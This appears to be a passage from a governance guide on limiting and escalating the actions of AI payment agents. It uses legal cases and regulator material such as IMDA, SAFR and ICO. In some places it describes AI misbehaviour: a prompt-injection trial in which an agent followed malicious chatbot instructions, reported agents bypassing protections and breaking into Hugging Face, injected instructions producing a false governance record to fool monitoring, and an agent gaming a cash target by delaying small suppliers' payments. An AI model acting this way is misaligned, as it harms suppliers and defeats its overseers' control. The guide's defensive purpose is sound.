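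In a trial by Google and Singapore government agencies, testers had a computer-use agent talk to a chatbot whose replies contained malicious instructions. In some instances, the agent followed the instructions and went to arbitrary web addresses. A list of permitted websites, one of the remedies IMDA suggests, could have blocked those visits even if the agent attempted them.

Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, enforces the limits on its payroll agent in hardware. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that states which employee records the agent may use, the contribution rates, the caps on expenses, and a ceiling for the total bank transfer. The ceiling is the sum of base salaries plus a margin. A secure area of the processor checks every action against the credential, blocks anything outside it and logs the attempt. The agent receives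 reference codes instead of salaries and account numbers, so an attacker can't trick it into revealing the real values. The hardware enforces the credential strictly, but it can't catch errors that stay within the credential's limits. For example, the ceiling wouldn't catch a swap of two employees' salaries, because the total would stay the same.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) describes six design tactics for setting such limits in regulated work. It uses *agency* to mean what an agent can see and affect, which is close to action-space. Its main argument is that people have fewer chances to correct a more autonomous agent, so the agent's agency has to be narrower. An agent that scans new legislation and posts summaries can run almost unattended because it can't change any official record. An agent that completes a whole procurement process alone, writing to official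 records at every step, would be the most valuable in theory but is the hardest to justify.

Three of the tactics affect what the agent can reach:

- *Tool provisioning* means adding or removing tools. The company could take away the payment agent's email tool and let clerks write to suppliers.
- *Tool fencing* keeps the tool but restricts its targets or the values it accepts. The payment tool might send money only to accounts already in the supplier database, and refuse amounts above the limit without an approval code.
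- *Write staging* makes the agent prepare a draft that takes effect only after a separate step. Payments could wait in a queue until five o'clock, so that the company can still cancel them. The delay is useful only if someone, or some software, examines the queue.

The other three tactics affect autonomy. A *checkpoint* is a point in an agent's work where it must stop until a person approves. In *escalation*, as Safin and Balta use the term, the agent itself stops and passes on a case it judges to be beyond it. A checkpoint still works when the agent is confidently wrong, but escalation doesn't, because it depends on the agent recognising its own difficulty. The third tactic, delegating part of the work to another agent, increases autonomy.

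In July 2026, MAS, together with banks and financial technology companies, proposed a similar approach called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). It covers agents that act on their own, for example by initiating payments. According to Fintech News Singapore, firms would authorise an action, trigger human review and record the decision before the agent carries it out. *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, by the law firm Rajah & Tann, explains that SAFR emphasises real-time limits because agents act faster than people can practically intervene. Even at the payment agent's slower pace, a person watching each payment go out would have little time for anything else. Baker McKenzie (2026), another law firm, notes that SAFR is not regulatory guidance and does not set supervisory expectations.

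An agent may be able to get around enforced limits by combining tools. For example, a cap on new payments does not stop an agent from redirecting money if it can change the account number on a payment that a clerk has already approved. Compliance staff should therefore ask testers to check outcomes as well as individual tools, for instance by trying to send €5,000 to an unapproved account through any combination of steps. IMDA likewise recommends attempting forbidden actions before launch to see whether the restrictions hold.

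Some limits are also hard to express as rules. No programmer can list every email that amounts to renegotiating a contract, but a second model that checks outgoing messages might catch many of them. IMDA accepts model-based safeguards for risks like this and advises adding monitoring or human review where a limit is less reliable.

### Whose authority the agent uses

The software can enforce a limit only if it can identify who is acting. If the agent logs in to the bank with the finance manager's password, the bank applies the manager's limits and records the manager as the payer. *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details* (Goh, 2026) reports that Chia Der Jiun, chief of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), warned consumers in November 2026 against giving agents their financial login details because safeguards are still too weak. MAS plans a common "know your agent"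 protocol that would let financial institutions check an agent's identity and authority.

IMDA recommends that a company give each agent its own verifiable identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. A central register should list all agents and their permissions so that the company can remove those it no longer needs. Permissions should be the minimum for the task (*least privilege*), expire after a set time or session, and not be transferable. Records should show whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular user.

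IMDA's rule of thumb is that users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. Otherwise, they could use the agent to get around the company's controls. A clerk with no access to executives' expense claims could ask the agent to summarise them, and a clerk with a €1,000 limit could ask it to pay €20,000.

The consultancy Knovel Engineering tested for this kind of leak at the property company City Developments. Its testers logged in to accounts with restricted access and asked increasingly indirect questions about other departments, such as the quarterly revenue of a hotel. They compared the answers with those from accounts with full access. They also supplied partly correct internal instructions to see whether the system would complete them.

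The rule also has to cover combinations of permissions. Companies often bar the clerk who edits a supplier's bank details from releasing payments to that supplier, so that fraud takes at least two people. The payment agent can do both, which no clerk can, even if each permission is one that some clerk has. The company could leave bank details to its staff or give them to a separate agent. Using a separate agent is weaker, because two agents that run on the same model and read the same forged letter may well make the same mistake.

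### Agents that hand work to other agents

The payment agent may itself delegate, for example by having one sub-agent read contracts and another settle disputed invoices. Safin and Balta warn that errors become harder to attribute when a sub-agent introduces them. Delegation can also weaken limits. If the payment agent starts five sub-agents, each with the full limit of €1,667, each could pay the same supplier €1,500, for a total of €7,500, without exceeding its limit. The payment agent may also fail to pass on written instructions, for instance by telling a sub-agent to settle a price difference but omitting the ban on renegotiating.

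To prevent this, an agent should never pass on more authority than it has. Each sub-agent should get only the tools for its part of the work, and its permissions should end with the task. All the agents should draw on one shared budget. IMDA suggests that agents exchange structured messages instead of free text, which makes them less likely to pass on unintended instructions. It concedes that current identity systems have trouble with agents that create sub-agents or act for several users with different permissions. Until those systems improve, a cautious company could bar the payment agent from creating other agents.

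### Relaxing limits as an agent proves reliable

Limits that suit an agent's first week may be too tight a year later. As agents take on longer tasks, people can't approve every step, and reviewers who see hundreds of harmless requests are likely to pay less attention to each one. *Graduated autonomy* means starting with tight limits and relaxing them as evidence of reliability builds up. The company can withdraw that autonomy after an incident. Under the threshold formula, if the error rate falls from 0.5% to 0.1%, the break-even loss rises from €1,667 to about €8,333, so continuing to review actions with smaller potential losses wastes money.

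GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, relaxed its limits in phases. In October 2025 it gave coding agents only to its own staff, only for low-risk systems, and without access to servers that would have connected the agents to more tools. It used this phase to set up central logging and test its safeguards. It planned to extend the agents in the second phase to developers in other agencies and then to contractors.

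Safin and Balta describe a public body whose agent classifies incoming documents and emails each one to the responsible unit. The designers considered having an expert approve every dispatch, but left this checkpoint out of the version in use because, as accuracy improved, they expected too few misdirected items to justify it. An expert now sees only the documents classified with low confidence. Safin and Balta give no error rates or confidence thresholds, so it is hard to judge whether the decision was sound. A document misclassified with high confidence goes out unreviewed, and the design relies on the recipient to notice the error. That is reasonable for a misdirected receipt, but less so if the wrong unit has read someone's medical details.

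The main objection to graduated autonomy is that a good record on routine cases is weak evidence of how an agent will handle rare ones. Suppose 13 of the payment agent's 130,000 payments in a quarter involve a forged request to change a bank account. If the agent fell for all 13, its error rate would rise by only 0.01 percentage points, which nobody would notice. Even catching all 13 would be weak evidence that the agent can reliably detect forgeries, because an agent that fell for one in five would still have about a 5% chance of doing the same.

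The record can also understate the agent's error rate, because the company knows about only the errors that someone finds. If reviewers check every payment and catch 60% of the wrong ones, they find six out of ten a day, and the apparent error rate is 0.3% instead of 0.5%. Putting 0.3% into the formula raises the threshold from €1,667 to €2,778. Worse reviewers would make the apparent error rate even lower, so careless review could lead the company to review less.

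An agent's track record in one setting may not carry over to another. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. The first attempt lost money. Results in Anthropic's offices improved substantially with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive. In late 2025, the same system lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Newer models would probably do better, but the relevant change was in the surroundings and the people using the system. A track record may also not carry over after a model update, because it belongs to a different agent. IMDA suggests that such an update may need a full governance review.

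These objections apply more strongly to relaxing all of an agent's limits at once than to relaxing them for one kind of action at a time. After several good quarters, the company might let the payment agent pay larger routine invoices from established suppliers without approval. The company would need different evidence, such as a test with 300 forged letters, to relax the limits on changed bank accounts. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% on such letters would have only about a 5% chance of catching all 300. The test would cover only the kinds of forgery the testers had thought of, so the company should keep reviewing payments to newly changed accounts even after the agent has passed.

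## Foreseeing legal and ethical edge cases

A company can only test its payment agent for problems somebody has thought of, as when it sends the agent 300 forged letters. A limit on the size of payments won't stop the problems that go untested. Compliance staff are well placed to look for these problems before launch because they usually know the law better than the engineers do and have less reason to assume the agent will behave properly.

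For GRC staff, an *edge case* occurs when an agent stays within its written permissions, or does something no rule covers, but the result is still unlawful or wrong. One example is the case in which an agent accepted a supplier's higher price by email.

A *malfunction* is a failure at the task, such as reading €1,300 as €13,000. In a *plain breach*, the agent breaks a written rule, for instance by paying €3,000 without approval when the limit is €1,667. Engineers can reduce malfunctions with a better model or an extra check, and prevent most breaches by building the rule into the tool. They can't apply either fix to an edge case until someone decides what the rule should be.

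Real incidents can combine a malfunction with a legal edge case. In the vending-machine experiment that Gardhouse and colleagues describe, the agent was supposed to make a profit but sold novelty metal cubes below cost, which was a malfunction. It also offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. This was also a malfunction, but a customer who relied on such a promise might have had a claim against the company, even if no rule covered what the agent could promise.

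### Statements that bind the company

Air Canada faced a claim of this kind over a chatbot. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to the airline's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The reply linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduction within a week. Air Canada refused to pay, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

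In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation by its website chatbot. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it had carelessly given misleading information, and that relying on this information was reasonable and caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers. The adjudicator took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

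The decision is a useful warning but a weak precedent. The legal academic Hedley (2024) told colleagues in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* that it was a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so the adjudicator did not have to decide whether a disclaimer would have protected the airline. The case was about a false statement, so it did not address when an agent's promise creates a contract.

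If an AI agent emails a supplier from the company's address and accepts a higher price, the supplier can plausibly argue that the company agreed, because the supplier can't see the agent's instructions. Courts have long dealt with similar arguments about employees who exceed their authority. The company should therefore treat the agent's email tool as a way of spending money. It could let the agent write freely about missing documents but allow only approved wording on prices and payment dates.

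### Decisions about individuals

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with her, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if she has explicitly consented. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, she can still give her view, contest the decision and demand that a human step in.

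The payment agent could meet all three conditions by marking a sole trader as a likely fraudster and suspending her payments. Suspending a limited company's payments would not count, because the article protects only natural persons. Even small sums can lead to a long dispute. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes a case that reached the EU's Court of Justice after a phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check.

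An earlier ruling by the court made it riskier to rely on a clerk confirming each suspension to stay outside Article 22, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA gave her her score but not how it had weighted the factors, and said its customers made the actual decisions.

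The Court of Justice (CJEU, 2023) ruled that calculating the score could itself be the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when a consumer had a poor score. When a score plays such a "determining role", Article 22 already applies to the company that produces it. The judges were concerned that people would otherwise lack legal protection, because SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing and the bank could not explain a calculation it had never seen.

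The judgment concerns a score that one company passes to another, so it does not settle cases where one company both runs the agent and employs the clerk. It still gives companies reason to worry about clerks who sign off in name only. If clerks have confirmed all of the agent's last 200 fraud warnings, a court may ask what they contributed. Even if the agent was right every time, the company would need to show that the clerks looked at the evidence and were free to disagree.

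British law has moved away from the EU's approach. The lawyer Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that on 5 February 2026, new Articles 22A to 22D on automated decision-making replaced a general ban with a more permissive system based on safeguards. Inside Privacy reports that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes it as "a right of challenge with safeguards". A company that operates in both the UK and the EU may therefore need different rules for the same agent.

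Whether a person is really involved matters in both systems. According to an article on the legal directory Chambers, the person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change the outcome. *UK's data protection reforms take effect*, by the law firm Travers Smith, contrasts this with rubber-stamping the machine's decision. The ICO (2026) has found evidence that organisations apply the idea of real involvement inconsistently.

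Agents make it harder to apply. The law firm Burges Salmon expects that reviewers will struggle to oversee an agent's whole decision process independently and to prove that their intervention was meaningful. For example, before the payment agent reports a sole trader as suspicious, it may have read forty emails and dismissed two innocent explanations. A clerk who sees only the warning and a one-line reason can reject the warning but has little basis for doing so.

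### Personal data used for a new purpose

Under both the EU and UK GDPR, an organisation needs a clear purpose for using personal data, and a new use generally has to be compatible with that purpose. This rule is called *purpose limitation*. An agent can violate it while opening only files it is allowed to open, because access permissions control which records the agent reads but usually not what it does with them.

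Suppose a sole trader writes that her invoice is late because she is having chemotherapy. The payment agent may read her email to sort out the invoice. If it later uses the email to predict that she won't finish the job and withholds an agreed advance, it has used health data for a purpose she could not have expected. The GDPR also gives health data extra protection.

The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a January 2026 report on agents, describes how agents might reuse information that an organisation collected for another purpose, look for new personal data without the person's knowledge, or infer sensitive facts while pursuing a harmless goal. The ICO wants organisations to assess whether their agent could infer such facts. If it could, they must either have a valid legal ground and tell people about the possibility, or restrict the agent technically. The ICO also warns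 against declaring a purpose so broad that it covers anything the agent might do.

It also tells organisations not to give an agent data just because it might be useful one day. Some people the ICO consulted objected that agents with too little data can't do much. The payment agent, for example, can't settle queries without reading emails, and the company can't control what suppliers write in them. The company could filter out medical details before the agent sees them, though a filter will miss some. It could also let the agent save notes about invoices but not about people.

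On 8 October 2026 the ICO announced that it was extending its scrutiny from AI developers to agents. Its director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, warned that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The ICO opened a call for evidence the same day. The 37-page document covers six themes, including automated decisions, fairness and purpose limitation (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The document is not binding, but the responses will inform a statutory code of practice that the ICO will take into account when enforcing the law.

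JD Supra's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications* points out that the January report isn't formal guidance either. The details may change, but the ICO's position on responsibility is firm. Elsewhere the ICO writes that agentic systems "must never take actions that break the law". Companies can't guarantee that through testing, so they have to accept the legal risk of the cases they failed to foresee.

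### Harm to outsiders

An agent may harm people who have no relationship with the company. Stan reports that the ICO questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments. In some reported cases, agents had bypassed protections, and some had reached outside systems such as Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a July break-in at Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. The state alleges, but still has to prove, that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, *Los Angeles Times*, 2026).

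If the agents did bypass protections, the incident was closer to a plain breach than to an edge case. But the allegation that the harm was foreseeable also matters for edge cases, because a company that has no rule for a situation may still be liable if a careful company would have had one. Suppose the payment agent also has a web browser, and a supplier emails it a link and a password for downloading an invoice. The password also opens other customers' invoices, and the agent downloads those to compare prices. A court may find this foreseeable even though nobody told the agent not to do it.

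A written list of possible harms could be used against managers, as some fear, if the company identified a danger and then ignored it. Failing to look for dangers is still a poor defence, because courts often consider what the company should have known as well as what it did know. It is safer to record what the company did about each danger and why it accepted any that remain.

### Lawful but wrong

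An agent can also do things that are probably legal but that the company would not want to defend, such as treating people unfairly. Suppose the payment agent is allowed to settle disputed invoices and finds that sole traders usually accept 80% of what they are owed, while large suppliers insist on the full amount. It starts offering every sole trader 80%. Each trader agrees to the offer, so the settlements may well be valid.

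Someone with authority should decide whether the company would be comfortable with this practice if its suppliers compared the terms they were offered, even if some people would call it ordinary haggling. That decision doesn't require a theory of fairness. The practice may also be legally riskier than it looks. The ICO describes fairness in data protection as not using personal data in ways that are unduly detrimental, unexpected or misleading to the people concerned. An agent that uses a sole trader's payment history to predict how little she will accept could breach that standard.

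Another kind of edge case arises when the company owes duties to a client and also has interests of its own. For example, a property manager's AI agent might pay for repairs with the flat owners' money. One contractor charges the owners slightly more but gives the property manager a rebate. An agent told to improve the manager's margins will choose that contractor. This could be illegal, depending on the contract and local law, but even where it is allowed, the owners would be right to feel cheated. The agent's instructions should state whose interests come first, since a goal written by one department will probably mention only that department's interests.

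The agent may also follow a goal so literally that it defeats the goal's purpose. If the payments manager asks it to reduce the number of disputed invoices, the quickest way is to pay them all, including bills the company does not owe. A clerk would understand that the manager wanted the disputes resolved correctly. To find such cases, compliance staff can ask how an agent could meet each target while making things worse.

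### Finding a case before launch

The following example combines several of these problems. The finance director tells the payment agent to keep at least €5 million in the bank at the end of each month, and the agent may choose the day each payment goes out. One month, paying everything due would leave only €4.6 million, so the agent has to hold back €400,000. It could delay two invoices of €200,000 each from large suppliers, but those suppliers would charge interest and might stop deliveries. Instead it delays 500 invoices of €800 each by three weeks, all from small suppliers, who rarely complain.

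None of the controls described earlier would catch this. The invoices are below the €1,667 review threshold, and reviewers look only at outgoing payments, not at ones the agent withholds. The cost to the company is also tiny. If the suppliers can charge 10% interest a year, three weeks on €400,000 comes to about €2,300, or €4.60 per invoice, and many suppliers won't claim it. But a sole trader who is owed €800 might need it to pay the rent.

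An agent breaks the contract if it pays a supplier after the agreed date. It could also lawfully pay large suppliers after ten days while making small ones wait the full thirty days their contracts allow. Compliance staff could identify both possibilities before launch.

*Obligation mapping* means listing what each tool can do and which legal duties that triggers. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) do this for nine categories of agents in *AI Agents Under EU Law*. They argue that an agent's legal position depends on the field it is used in, its external actions and whose rights those actions affect, and hardly at all on its internal design. They recommend that providers, which supply AI systems, make an exhaustive inventory of the agent's actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. A *deployer*, an organisation that uses an AI system, can draw up the same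 inventory.

Their entry for finance agents covers processing invoices and triggering payments. It lists the GDPR, because of employees' and vendors' data, and the EU AI Act, under which an agent that judges creditworthiness can be a high-risk system. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. The entry does not mention late payment, so a company that copied it would miss the 500 small suppliers. The company would be more likely to find them by mapping the payment agent's own tools.

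| Tool | Duties to check | What could go wrong in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Contract archive | Payment terms, confidentiality | The agent reads the due date but may still choose a later one |
| Supplier database | Data protection law for sole traders | Notes about who tolerates delays become profiles of individuals |
| Email | Contract law, liability for misleading statements | The agent blames the delay on the bank |
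| Payment tool | Sanctions law, late-payment law, limits on automated decisions | The controls cover releasing money but not withholding it |

A map starts from the law, so it is less likely to reveal the lawful version. In a *pre-mortem*, a method popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein, participants instead assume that the project has already gone badly and explain why. For the payment agent, the compliance officer might gather the payments manager, an engineer, a buyer and two clerks and say: "It is next June. A newspaper reports that we drove a family business into insolvency, and the agent followed every rule. What happened?"

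Everyone assumes the project has failed and writes down an explanation before anyone speaks, so that the clerks don't just agree with the manager. Assuming failure also makes criticism easier, because nobody has to predict that a colleague's project will fail. One clerk might write that the team has always paid the smallest suppliers first when cash was short. That custom was never in the manual, so it isn't in the agent's instructions either. The results depend on who attends, and a meeting of engineers and managers without the clerks would probably have missed this custom.

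The company can then turn the explanation into a test. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes a register that links each of an agent's capabilities to a risk and an example, and a *scenario bank* of repeatable tests based on those risks. For the payment agent, testers could build a copy of the payment system with invented suppliers and a cash shortfall of €400,000. They would then swap the "large" and "small" labels on the suppliers, keep everything else the same, and see whether the agent changes whose payments it delays.

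One run of a scenario is not enough, because an agent that singles out small suppliers in 10% of runs has about a 12% chance of passing all 20 runs and about a 4% chance of passing all 30. Khan and colleagues would also combine the results of all scenarios, such as how quickly the safeguards detect a problem and how much harm remains, into a "Risk Coverage Score". A company could use the score to compare versions of its agent. But the score measures how well the safeguards handle risks that someone has already identified, so the company can learn little from a high score about edge cases missing from the register.

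The company could also ask the people affected. The GDPR already requires an organisation to assess the impact of high-risk uses of personal data and, where appropriate, to seek the views of the people concerned. Calling a dozen small suppliers would take a day or two. They might say that they can cope with a late payment if they hear about it a week ahead, or that they never complain because they fear losing the contract. The agent would have taken their silence to mean that delays do little harm. Suppliers may be just as reluctant to tell the company this directly, so a trade association could be a better source.

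Based on these findings, the company sets the payment tool to pay every undisputed invoice by its due date unless a person approves a delay. If there isn't enough cash, the agent stops and the finance director decides who waits. For the lawful version, the company sets the same waiting time for suppliers of every size or chooses to pay the small ones sooner.

### Whether any list can be complete

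A sceptic might argue that compliance staff cannot list every way an agent could go wrong, because companies use agents so that nobody has to specify each step. However many edge cases staff find before launch, they will meet others afterwards. The ICO accepts part of this argument. It expects that it will become harder to specify fully what a user wants as agents gain freedom, learn more and work in less predictable surroundings.

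A company can limit an action without foreseeing every reason the agent might have for it. The due-date rule blocks an unapproved payment delay whether the agent is trying to meet a cash target or following a hidden instruction in a supplier's email. Someone still has to recognise that delaying a payment can do harm, but the list of harmful actions is much shorter than the list of their possible causes.

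This reply works best for actions that software can recognise, such as a payment or a changed bank account, and less well for the wording of emails. A limit on single payments also can't stop an agent from always making small suppliers wait longest, if each payment is acceptable on its own. For statements, uses of data and patterns across many cases, the company still needs its imperfect list and should add new cases as they turn up.

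Limits also prevent some good decisions. A strict due-date rule would make the agent pay an invoice that it correctly flags as suspected fraud, so the rule needs an exception and a person to approve it. If the company can neither foresee the harm nor limit the action, it can choose not to give the agent the task. The ICO points out that organisations without full control over an agent's behaviour still control whether to deploy it. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk systems whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the EU AI Act's requirements.

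## When and to whom decisions are escalated

Under the due-date rule, the agent pays every undisputed invoice on time unless a person approves a delay. Someone with the knowledge and authority to decide therefore has to hear about a doubtful invoice before it falls due. Passing a decision to such a person is called *escalation*. Safin and Balta use the word only for cases an agent itself judges it can't handle, but a checkpoint or a software rule can also send a case to a person.

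### Escalation, notification and logging

Suppose an AI agent receives a letter saying that a supplier has a new bank account. If the agent updates the record, pays the next invoice and writes a line in a file, that is *logging*. If it also emails the payments manager, that is *notification*. It escalates the decision only if it holds the payment until she answers. The log may help someone investigate a fraud and the email may help the company try to recover the money, but neither prevents the payment.

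*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines escalation as suspending the agent's work, sending the decision to a higher authority, and resuming only after a response. This requires software that keeps a list of waiting cases, contacts the approver and returns the answer to the agent. The higher authority can also be another agent with wider permissions. That would be a poor choice for the forged bank letter, because the forgery could fool both agents.

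Much of what companies call escalation is only notification. The white paper on SAFR, Singapore's proposed safeguards for financial agents, describes current practice as "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag". *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) quotes this line and reports the paper's criticism that such messages have no deadline and leave no audit record. Knight Capital's 97 emails had the same weakness because nobody had to answer them, and the router started trading anyway.

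An agent escalates single cases to a reviewer, who usually has minutes or hours to decide. The reviewer escalates to someone more senior when a case exceeds her authority or several cases form a pattern. For example, she can herself reject one forged letter requesting a change of account. If three arrive in a morning, somebody is probably targeting the company, and she needs to tell the payments manager and the compliance officer. If they want to keep accepting such requests by letter despite the attacks, senior management should decide. The board should hear about losses or breaches large enough to raise doubts about using the agent, and the company must by law report some incidents to a regulator.

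The reviewer should also be able to bypass her own manager and take a case straight to compliance staff, who need the power to stop the agent. For example, if the agent delays payments to small suppliers because the payments manager gave it a cash target, that manager is a poor judge of whether it should stop.

### Choosing the triggers

IMDA lists four kinds of action that should require approval. The first is *high-stakes* actions, such as editing sensitive data, making a final decision in medicine or law, or doing something that may create liability. X0PA, a recruitment software company in IMDA's case studies, keeps people in charge of shortlisting and final selection for this reason. The second is *irreversible* actions, which include every payment. The third is *atypical* behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's work or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the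 median. The fourth is *user-defined* actions, which let more cautious users set extra limits. For example, a buyer might want to approve every invoice above €500 on her project. Users can add to the company's triggers but should not be able to remove any.

A company can't apply this list literally to the payment agent, because all 2,000 daily payments would go to a reviewer. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a paper on agents that pay one another through blockchains, has a narrower list for payments. A small payment for a pre-approved purchase can go through automatically, while a new counterparty, an unusual amount or a change in the agent's payment permissions should trigger escalation. After a severe anomaly, the agent should lose its authority to pay, at least for a time.

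Software can test all of these conditions, even when the agent states a wrong answer with confidence. Cyber Sierra, which makes an agent that fills in security questionnaires, uses another method that does not rely on the agent's stated confidence. Two automatic checks score each answer, and the system ends the run if the agent fails to pass both within three attempts. One of the checks is a language model, so it can be wrong too. The payments company could use a similar rule to send an invoice to a clerk after the agent fails three times to match it with a contract.

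### What the reviewer sees

IMDA advises companies to keep approval requests short and state the risk clearly, with a confidence score where that helps, instead of sending reviewers long logs. For simple actions, reviewers can approve or reject. For complicated ones, it may be more useful to let them edit the agent's plan before the agent starts. For high-risk actions, companies can require reviewers to give a written reason before they approve or reject.

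Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, translates complex commands into plain language before asking for approval. In IMDA's example, a line of code becomes a short explanation that the agent will make a compressed copy of the database and leave the original unchanged. A useful request from the payment agent might read:

> A €4,800 payment to a plumbing firm is due Friday and needs your decision. The firm's bank account changed on Tuesday after a letter from an address it has not used before. If the letter is forged and we pay, we will probably not recover the money. Could you call the firm on the number in its contract before you approve or reject the payment?

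If the agent writes the whole request, it may leave out the unfamiliar address because it has already decided the letter is genuine. The payment software should therefore fill in the facts from the company's records, including the amount, the date of the change and the telephone number. The source of the number is especially important because a reviewer who calls the number on a forged letter will reach the forger.

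The company also has to decide how long an approval lasts. In CodeBuddy, permission to edit files expires when the session ends, while permission to run a type of command lasts for the whole project, though the system can prompt the user again if a later command looks riskier than the one they approved. For payments, approval of one new bank account should not cover the next change of account.

A sound approval can also become outdated within minutes. Muro's *After 'Allow'* describes a $42,000 supplier payment that passes every check and joins the queue. Three minutes later the supplier comes under fraud review, and two minutes after that the payment is ready to execute. The payment tool therefore has to recheck anything that can change, such as the sanctions list, the fraud flags and the account number, just before it sends the money.

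### When nobody answers

IMDA recommends refusing an action by default when approvers are unreachable, or when an agent attempts something new that the company has no approval policy for. Otherwise, a fraudster could get a payment through by sending the request on a public holiday. An agent could also learn that unanswered requests succeed.

Refusal can also do harm. If the only reviewer is ill, refusing every payment on her list leaves suppliers unpaid, including the sole traders the due-date rule was supposed to protect. Time limits should therefore be set by counting back from when the harm would occur. For an invoice due on Friday, the reviewer might have until Thursday noon, her deputy until Friday morning, and the payments manager until the bank's cut-off time.

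Sometimes it is unclear what refusing an agent's request would mean. If an agent suspects a sole trader of fraud and asks to suspend her payments, refusing would send money to a possible fraudster. But holding the money until someone answers would amount to suspending her automatically, which may breach Article 22 of the GDPR. A reasonable compromise is to hold only the suspicious invoice for a short time and keep escalating the case until someone decides. If waiting does harm whichever fallback is used, someone with authority should choose the fallback in advance.

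IMDA also suggests basing the response to an alert on its severity. Lower-priority alerts can wait for a scheduled review, while more serious ones may require halting the agent until a person has assessed them. In a catastrophic failure, the company may have to shut the agent down and use a substitute. For supplier payments, that probably means clerks paying urgent invoices by hand, so some of them need to keep that skill.

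### How SAFR checks an action before it runs

SAFR would place a checkpoint between each of an agent's decisions and its execution. It is not regulatory guidance, and Baker McKenzie adds that it does not anticipate any. Rajah & Tann describe four components that work on the *governance envelope*, a shared record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence.

For the €4,800 payment, the check would run as follows:

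1. The *agent identity* component compares the agent with a register. An unregistered agent gets no further.
2. The *controls repository* supplies the rules that apply to the payment, drawn from law, company policy, product rules and users' own instructions.
3. The *disposition engine* tests the payment against those rules and chooses one of four outcomes: deny, escalate, auto-execute or observe.
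4. The *audit log* records the decision in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed.

According to Boksic, the third step depends on five factors: whether the action is reversible, how much money is involved, how badly it could affect customers, how sensitive it is for regulators, and whether it is new or abnormal. The engine might deny a payment to a sanctioned company, escalate the payment to the plumber's new account, and pay a routine invoice automatically.

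"Observe" is the least protective of the outcomes that let someone look at a case. Fintech News Singapore explains that the action goes ahead but the system flags it for monitoring. This kind of notification suits a slightly unusual payment to a regular supplier, because the company could recover the money from them. Using it for a payment to a new account would be a mistake.

A firm can have the agent produce the envelope itself or install a gateway that intercepts an existing agent's calls to other systems. The gateway is harder to fool. Boksic reports that, according to the white paper, an attacker's hidden instructions could make an agent write an envelope that describes false but consistent steps. The remedy is to compare the envelope with a separate record of what the agent did. This argument is a good one, although Boksic has an interest in it because his employer, Treblle, sells software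 that makes such records.

Under SAFR, each firm sets its own thresholds, and a badly chosen threshold will send the wrong cases to reviewers however well the software enforces it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that outsiders may be unable to inspect the limits such checks enforce, and proposes that firms also publish a statement of what each agent may do and how well they have tested its limits.

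### How many cases reviewers can handle

An escalation rule also has to fit the number of reviewers. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, treats human attention as the scarce resource in supervising agents and argues that an escalation policy has to balance the delay and distraction of asking a person against the risk of letting the agent act alone.

Suppose the payment agent escalates 10% of its 2,000 daily payments and each review takes six minutes. Reviewers then have 200 cases and 20 hours of work a day. If the trigger catches eight of the ten wrong payments, it is a good trigger, since picking 200 payments at random would catch only one on average. But 192 of the 200 alerts are still false, and reviewers may tire of them.

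The trigger only sends a wrong payment to a reviewer, who still has to notice the error. If she catches 60% of the errors she sees, as in the earlier threshold calculation, the company stops 4.8 of the day's ten wrong payments.

The next table shows what happens if the company escalates fewer or more payments. The numbers of wrong payments caught at 3% and 25% are estimates, which assume that the company escalates the most suspicious payments first and that each further batch contains fewer errors.

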